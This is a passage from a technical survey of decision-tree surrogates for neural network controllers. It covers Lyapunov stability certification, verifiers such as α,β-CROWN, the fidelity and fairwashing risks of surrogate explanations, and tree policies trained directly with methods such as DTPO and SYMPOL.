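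A tree with 20 equal constant leaves between −1 and 1 copies this teacher to within 0.1, so it meets the first condition. Doubling the number of leaves halves the final band. The tree can't meet the second condition because its output jumps at the goal. Putting the goal inside a leaf with u = 0 removes the jump, but the error is then 2|x|, which is too large. A linear leaf can meet the condition even if it is inaccurate. For example, u = −1.5x has an error of 0.5|x|, and x shrinks by about 5% per step. The kind of leaf at the goal therefore matters more for stability than the average error.

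Fabiani and Goulart did not study trees, but the first part of their argument also applies to a tree because it uses only the size of the error. The second part applies if the final neighbourhood lies inside a single linear leaf.

They tested their conditions on six systems of masses connected by springs and dampers, with networks of 41 to 73 units. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes to compute the exact worst-case error. All six networks met the first condition by a wide margin. In one case, the worst error was 0.002 and the limit was 1.52. The limits are high partly because they guarantee only that V falls by 0.01% per step outside the final neighbourhood. Four networks also met the second condition. The other two performed almost exactly like their teachers in simulation, so a controller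 that fails the test may still be stable.

The argument also works in the other direction, which matters when a network stays in control and a tree serves only for verification. If the tree is provably stable and the network's output differs from the tree's by at most a small amount throughout the region, the network also brings the system near the goal. For a policy that only chooses between pushes of −1 and 1, every disagreement is an error of 2, so the method is of little use unless the two controllers always agree.

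### Networks with their own certificates

In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to verify the stability of a network controller was to check the state space cell by cell. Trees therefore had a large advantage. Since 2021, several groups have certified networks directly by training a controller and a Lyapunov function together.

Dai and colleagues represent both the controller and the Lyapunov function as ReLU networks. They use a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each unit that can be on or off, to search a box around the goal for the state that most violates the Lyapunov conditions. If the program finds a violation, they train the networks further to correct it and search again. If it finds none, the conditions hold throughout the box.

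The whole process took 8 seconds for a pendulum, 16 minutes for a drone in a vertical plane (six state variables) and 66 hours for a drone in three dimensions (twelve), using the faster of the two training methods for each task. A network approximated the equations of motion, so the certificate applies to an approximate model, as in VIPER's proof. For the twelve-variable drone this approximation was rough, and V sometimes rose in simulations with the true equations, although the drone always reached the goal.

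Proving that V falls throughout a box is also wasteful, because the proof certifies only the level set inside the box. If the level set is the largest ball that fits, it fills 79% of a square but only 8% of a six-dimensional cube. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) therefore requires V to fall only where it is below ρ. The certified region is then the part of the box where V is below ρ, and it can touch the sides of the box as long as the next state stays inside.

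*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds the verifier into the training. The method divides the box into small cells and computes an upper bound on the worst violation in each. Training lowers these bounds directly, instead of correcting individual bad states, and any cell that still fails is cut in two. For cart-pole, the number of cells grew from 12,480 to 3.8 million in 49 minutes of training. The verifier α,β-CROWN then completed the proof, starting from the same cells.

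| Controller | System | State variables | Verification time | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (Bastani and colleagues) | Cart-pole | 4 | 3.9 s | contains a box of 0.000013 |
| Network (Shi and colleagues) | Cart-pole | 4 | 2.7 s | 1.35 |
| Network (Shi and colleagues) | Drone in a plane | 6 | 49 s | 54.39 |
| Network (Shi and colleagues) | Drone in a plane, state estimated from measurements | 8 | 0.8 h | 0.0000011 |

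The two cart-pole rows are not a controlled comparison because they use different computers, force limits and models. The tree's certified region is also larger than the box in the table, and the network's proof takes 68 seconds without the cells from training. Even so, verification speed on cart-pole is no longer a reason to prefer a tree. The 2024 method took 1.1 hours for the drone in the third row and certified a region one-sixteenth as large.

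Certifying networks remains difficult in other ways. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, has only worked on systems with few state variables. Near the goal, V and its decrease both approach zero, which makes a strict decrease hard to confirm numerically. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude a small zone around the goal in their November 2026 experiments. They acknowledge that this can at best prove "practical stability", meaning that the system gets close to the goal and stays close but may not converge to it. Their two test systems had only two state variables each. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) sets out the Lyapunov conditions in a form that control engineers can give to a standard verifier.

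Near the goal, a tree with linear leaves has no such numerical problem, because a single linear formula applies there and classical control theory covers it exactly. A ReLU network is also linear near the goal if none of its units switches on or off there, so the same local proof works for it. VIPER's stability proof uses only the leaf that contains the goal, so it certifies only a linear controller. It is therefore weak evidence that trees are easier to prove stable than networks.

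A tree's structure could help more in a proof that spans several leaves. Chen and colleagues describe older methods for systems made of linear pieces, which need a list of every piece and the pieces it can lead to. This list is short for a tree with ten linear leaves and a linear system, but a deep network can have far too many pieces to list. Chen and colleagues avoid the list by using one program to generate a candidate Lyapunov function and another to search for a state where it fails. Unlike the later methods, theirs doesn't retrain the network controller.

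Neither approach can certify an unstable controller, and a controller can earn a reward for keeping the pole up without being stable. Bastani and colleagues had to fit a new tree to a model-based teacher. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also begin by training their network to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, because training from random weights often fails. A certified network could serve as the teacher for a tree. If the tree's worst-case error in imitating the network is small enough and its leaf at the goal is linear, the tree is stable too. The number of leaves it needs depends on how much error the network's certificate allows.

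## What a surrogate tree shows about the network, and when to use the tree instead

The argument for explaining and verifying a network through a surrogate tree has four steps:

1. The tree agrees with the network.
2. A person can follow the tree.
3. So the person knows why the network acts as it does.
4. So whatever someone proves about the tree also holds for the network.

The first two claims conflict, because a tree that agrees with the network everywhere is usually too large to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that a readable explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any readable explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that users can't trust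 the explanations at all.

Users can catch some of these errors by running both models on the same input and discarding the explanation when the outputs differ. Even when the outputs match, the tree may have reached its answer differently from the network.

### The same outputs for different reasons

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still use different inputs from the model it explains. In the proof, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so their outputs always match. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors that measure the same pole angle. The surrogate predicts the network's pushes perfectly while both sensors work, but its predictions can be wrong if one fails.

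Test inputs that break the link would expose the difference. If x₁ and x₂ varied independently around zero, the two models would agree only half the time. *Position* (2026) recommends testing explanations in general by changing the data so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail, then checking whether the explanation still predicts the model's behaviour. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports tests of this kind on language-type tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. The simplified models matched the originals better on familiar data than on systematically different data. In some cases the original worked on the new data and the simplified version failed, and in others the reverse happened. These simplified models were not trees, but a tree fitted to recorded inputs has the same weakness.

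Proof that two policies behave identically does not show that they use their inputs in the same way. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) used formal verification to compare the complete behaviour of trained policies, including every random outcome. They found policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but differ in how much weight they give to each input.

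A surrogate can also suggest that a model uses a feature it doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to predict scores that the program computes from other information. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

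A surrogate tree is best treated as a source of hypotheses about the network. If the tree tests the pole's angular velocity, a researcher can change that input alone and see whether the network's push changes. Hada and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the internal features of an image classifier.

### Surrogates that mislead people

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how much a faithful but misleading surrogate affects trust. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and asked 47 law students which information a risk model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. The model was a set of nested if-then rules, so they could show it to some participants directly.

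They then fitted three other sets of rules to the model's outputs. Each of 41 participants saw either the model or one of the surrogates and decided whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
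| Surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, but the differences are large. Trust depended on which variables the rules named, although the researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. An explanation could omit race and still have high fidelity because other variables in the records are correlated with race. In a follow-up, six other participants could ask for different explanations of the same model, including one organised by race, and only one of them trusted the model.

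The order of tests in a tree can also mislead. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins and never to ogres. A tree can represent this rule perfectly by testing either species or salary first. In a sample of six elves and four ogres, where half of each group earns more than 10 coins, a split on salary leaves a Gini impurity of 0.24 and a split on species leaves 0.30. CART therefore tests salary first, and a casual reader may think species matters little.

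Wilhelm and Zweig prove that, if the attributes are independent, CART first tests the condition that the fewest applicants meet. A bank that chooses the sample can therefore add elves until the question about species moves to the bottom of the tree, or disappears from it if a regulator has limited the tree's depth.

A balanced sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bank accepts all high earners, refuses all low earners and accepts medium earners only if they are elves. Half of the applicants are medium earners, and the rest divide evenly between high and low. Half of all ogres are refused a loan that an elf with the same salary would get, but CART still splits on salary first because that leaves an impurity of 0.333, against 0.375 for species. Acceptance rates show the discrimination more clearly than the top of the tree does, because the bank accepts 75% of elves and 25% of ogres.

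*Fairwashing* (2019) gives a name to surrogates that closely match an unfair model but look much fairer, where unfairness is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Such a surrogate is easy to build when the minority is small. Suppose a model accepts 70% of the majority and 20% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the applicants. A surrogate that accepts 70% of both groups has to disagree with the model on only half of the minority, or 5% of all applicants, which gives it 95% fidelity and zero measured unfairness.

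In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such surrogates also work on new cases and for other models, which makes them hard to detect. They propose computing the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, one fair-looking surrogate is little evidence that the model is fair.

### When a proof about the tree covers the network

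A safety proof depends only on the network's outputs, not on how the network computes them, so a proof about the tree carries over if the two act alike in every state that matters. Exact conversion guarantees this for all states, but a safety proof needs less. Suppose a verifier has computed a set R that contains every state the system can reach under the tree, and no state in R is forbidden. If the network takes the same action as the tree everywhere in R, the network is safe too. The system starts in R, and the network's first action is the same as the tree's, so the next state is also in R, and the same argument applies at every later step. Disagreements outside R don't affect safety because the system never reaches those states.

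The tree divides R into pieces with one action each, so the only remaining step is to check that the network takes that action throughout each piece. Network verifiers are best at checking single decisions like these.

A small tree will usually differ from the network somewhere in R. If the commands are continuous, the verifier can allow an error of up to e in the tree's command at every step, compute the resulting larger reachable set, and check that the network stays within e of the tree throughout that set. Fabiani and Goulart's stability argument has the same form. If the actions are discrete, the verifier can follow both possible actions wherever the two controllers might differ. Both methods enlarge the reachable set, so a large disagreement can make the proof fail.

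Average fidelity can't replace these checks. If a tree matches the network in all of 20,000 random test states, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.015% at 95% confidence, and those disagreements could occur in states where a wrong action is fatal. The multi-drone study, which simulated such disagreements with random actions, therefore gives an estimate for the networks, not a proof.

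A fault in the tree doesn't necessarily appear in the network either. In toy Pong, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted lost from one starting position, but the network did not lose from the same position. A verifier's counterexample is still useful for testing the network, because anyone with a simulator can start the network in the same state.

### Movement phases in a running robot

A surrogate can be useful without proof if it helps researchers decide what to investigate. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) looked for phases in the movement of half-cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units each and an average return of 9,668.

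Yasui and colleagues identified the phases by clustering, not with a tree. They recorded 5,000 states, placed them on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together, and grouped them. They tried 2 to 20 groups and chose ten, the number that made the next group easiest to predict from the current one. For nine of the groups, one particular group came next more than 70% of the time. The groups correspond to recognisable movements, such as flying through the air, landing on the front leg and pulling in the rear leg.

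Two phases commonly followed phase 5, in which the runner takes off again. In 276 cases the runner went straight back to phase 0, the start of the cycle. In 244 cases it went through four extra phases, starting with phase 6, in which it leans further back and has to recover.

Yasui and colleagues then fitted an explainable boosting machine for each phase, which predicts each joint torque as a sum of separate functions of the 17 state variables. Each function combines many small trees, so the result is a set of curves, not a single tree that can be read from root to leaf. R² ranged from 0.61 when the front leg lands to 0.90 in phase 5. The speed at which the body was tilting contributed much more to the predicted torques before a move to phase 6 than before a return to phase 0. Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy switches between the two patterns according to this speed.

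That hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A variable's contribution depends partly on how much it varies, so a wider range of tilting speeds before phase 6 could produce the same result without any change in the network's rule. The phases also come from the runner's movements, which depend on its body and the ground as well as the network. To test the hypothesis, researchers could take states from phase 5, change only the tilting speed, and see whether the network's torques and the next phase change.

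### A decision path as evidence for a language model

A language model that explains an agent's behaviour may invent reasons. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, therefore include a path from a surrogate tree in the model's prompt. They fit the tree to the agent's actions with DAgger and translate the tests on the current state's path into words. In a simulated rescue mission, a path that tests only for unexplored rooms suggests that the agent is exploring, even if it can see rubble that it could clear.

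The evaluation covered the rescue mission, Pacman and a simple grid world. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew each agent's true strategy and could grade the explanations against it. The hardest cases were states in which an exploring agent and a rescuing agent would take the same action. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90% of these cases if it was given the decision path. It named the right strategy in none of them if it was given recorded states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour. Without the path, it assumed the agent was trying to rescue someone. The path also reduced the number of invented facts.

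The path also usually helped GPT-4 predict the agent's next action. For exploring and rescuing agents, its predictions were right 80% to 95% of the time with the path in all but one kind of case, and less often without it. The exception was a rescuing agent about to reach its immediate goal, where accuracy was 40% with the path and 75% with recorded states and actions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the path contains only the tests behind the current action, which rarely reveal the agent's next goal.

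In a study with 29 participants, people predicted an agent's next action better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, and about as well as with explanations from a human expert. Explanations based on recorded states and actions were much less helpful for prediction, but participants liked them just as much and failed to recognise invented facts. User ratings alone would therefore not have shown the benefit of the tree.

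The agents followed hand-written rules, so a tree suited them well, and the study doesn't show how well the method works for a deep network. The study also used four language models that newer ones have since replaced. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not match the agent's decision process, but argue that people also make useful predictions about each other from imperfect models.

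### Rudin's case for interpretable models

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If the tree makes the decision, its tests are the reasons for it. An opaque model with a surrogate also gives engineers two models to debug instead of one.

Rudin disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter 1% of those items incorrectly, most COMPAS forms contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different learning methods varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of method, because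 it led the team to errors in the data.

Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables. For networks that control machines or classify images, there are several replies. A network may be needed to find a good policy, even if a tree can carry it out. VIPER supports this because it found a perfect cart-pole tree, while an older method for training trees directly fell far short. A network may also perform better than a tree, as on half-cheetah. And a network may already be in service, or belong to a company that won't reveal it, so an outsider can only query it and fit a surrogate.

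Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies can earn more from secret models. She considers the extra effort worthwhile when a wrong decision has serious consequences. For vision, she argues that developers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. NBDT did something similar on ImageNet, although its tree did not explain the network's features.

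### Trees trained without a teacher

Two newer methods test whether a tree needs a teacher at all. DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), from Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, borrows the idea behind PPO: make actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeats these steps:

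1. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action it took.
2. Compute new target probabilities for each visited state by moving the old ones along the gradient.
3. Fit a new regression tree to these targets with a greedy method like CART.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective.

For example, if a leaf gives each push a probability of 0.5 and pushing right has an advantage of 1, the target for that state becomes 0.73 for right and 0.27 for left (with a step size of 1). The gradient changes the targets and never passes through the tree, so the jumps in the tree's output at thresholds don't matter. Every tenth round, DTPO tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action, and it returns the best such tree. A small network estimates returns during training but isn't part of the final policy.

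Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER's teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN). The table gives average returns over three training runs for six of the tasks.

| Task | DTPO tree | VIPER tree | DQN (VIPER's teacher) | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 494 | 367 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, pole starts hanging down | 414 | 444 | 599 | 517 |
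| Pendulum with two torques | −628 | −207 | −154 | −149 |
| Slippery 12 × 12 maze | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Crossing a dangerous 3D grid | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. VIPER's tree failed completely in the 3D grid because its teacher did, while DTPO tended to do well where PPO did. The choice of learning method therefore explains much of the difference, and VIPER might have succeeded in the 3D grid with a better teacher. The pendulum results show that distillation can still do better if a good teacher is available. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally.

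DTPO refits the whole tree in every round, so each batch of data must be large enough to preserve what the previous tree had learned. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which instead adjusts a tree of fixed depth. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every input variable. When the tree chooses an action, each node uses only the variable with the highest score and rounds a sigmoid to 0 or 1, so the tree always has ordinary axis-aligned tests. The program ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. This method, called the straight-through estimator, gives only an approximate gradient, but the tree needs no hardening after training.

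To keep training stable, SYMPOL collects more steps per update as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial number. Like DTPO, it uses a network to estimate returns during training. Marton and colleagues compared it with trees distilled from a network and with a hardened soft tree:

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
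| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous torque | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| Grid with a gap in a lava wall | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average after pruning, compared with 60 for distilled trees of depth 5 and 292 for those of depth 8. They did much better than distilled trees on the pendulum and in the lava grid, but distilled trees did as well or slightly better on Acrobot and mountain car. On lunar lander, SYMPOL produced the best small tree, but it was still far worse than the network. A larger distilled tree can close that gap. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves and obtained a tree with a return of 233. So training a tree directly helps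 most when the tree has to be small, and some tasks may need a tree with more tests than a person can read.

Marton and colleagues also show how reading a policy can reveal a fault. They trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a small grid containing lava, with the goal always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task every time, but its tests showed that it only followed the wall and avoided lava, without checking for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen this by reading their weights. A new tree, trained with random positions, tested for the goal and solved the changed grids. If the original tree had been a surrogate for a network, the researchers would first have had to check whether the network shared the fault.

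Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. If performance is measured by return alone, this rule would require a tree on cart-pole, but would allow a network on lunar lander if the tree has to be small enough to read. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to also report how well interpretable methods perform. This would take little time on simple control tasks, since SYMPOL trains a tree for a million steps in less than 30 seconds on average.
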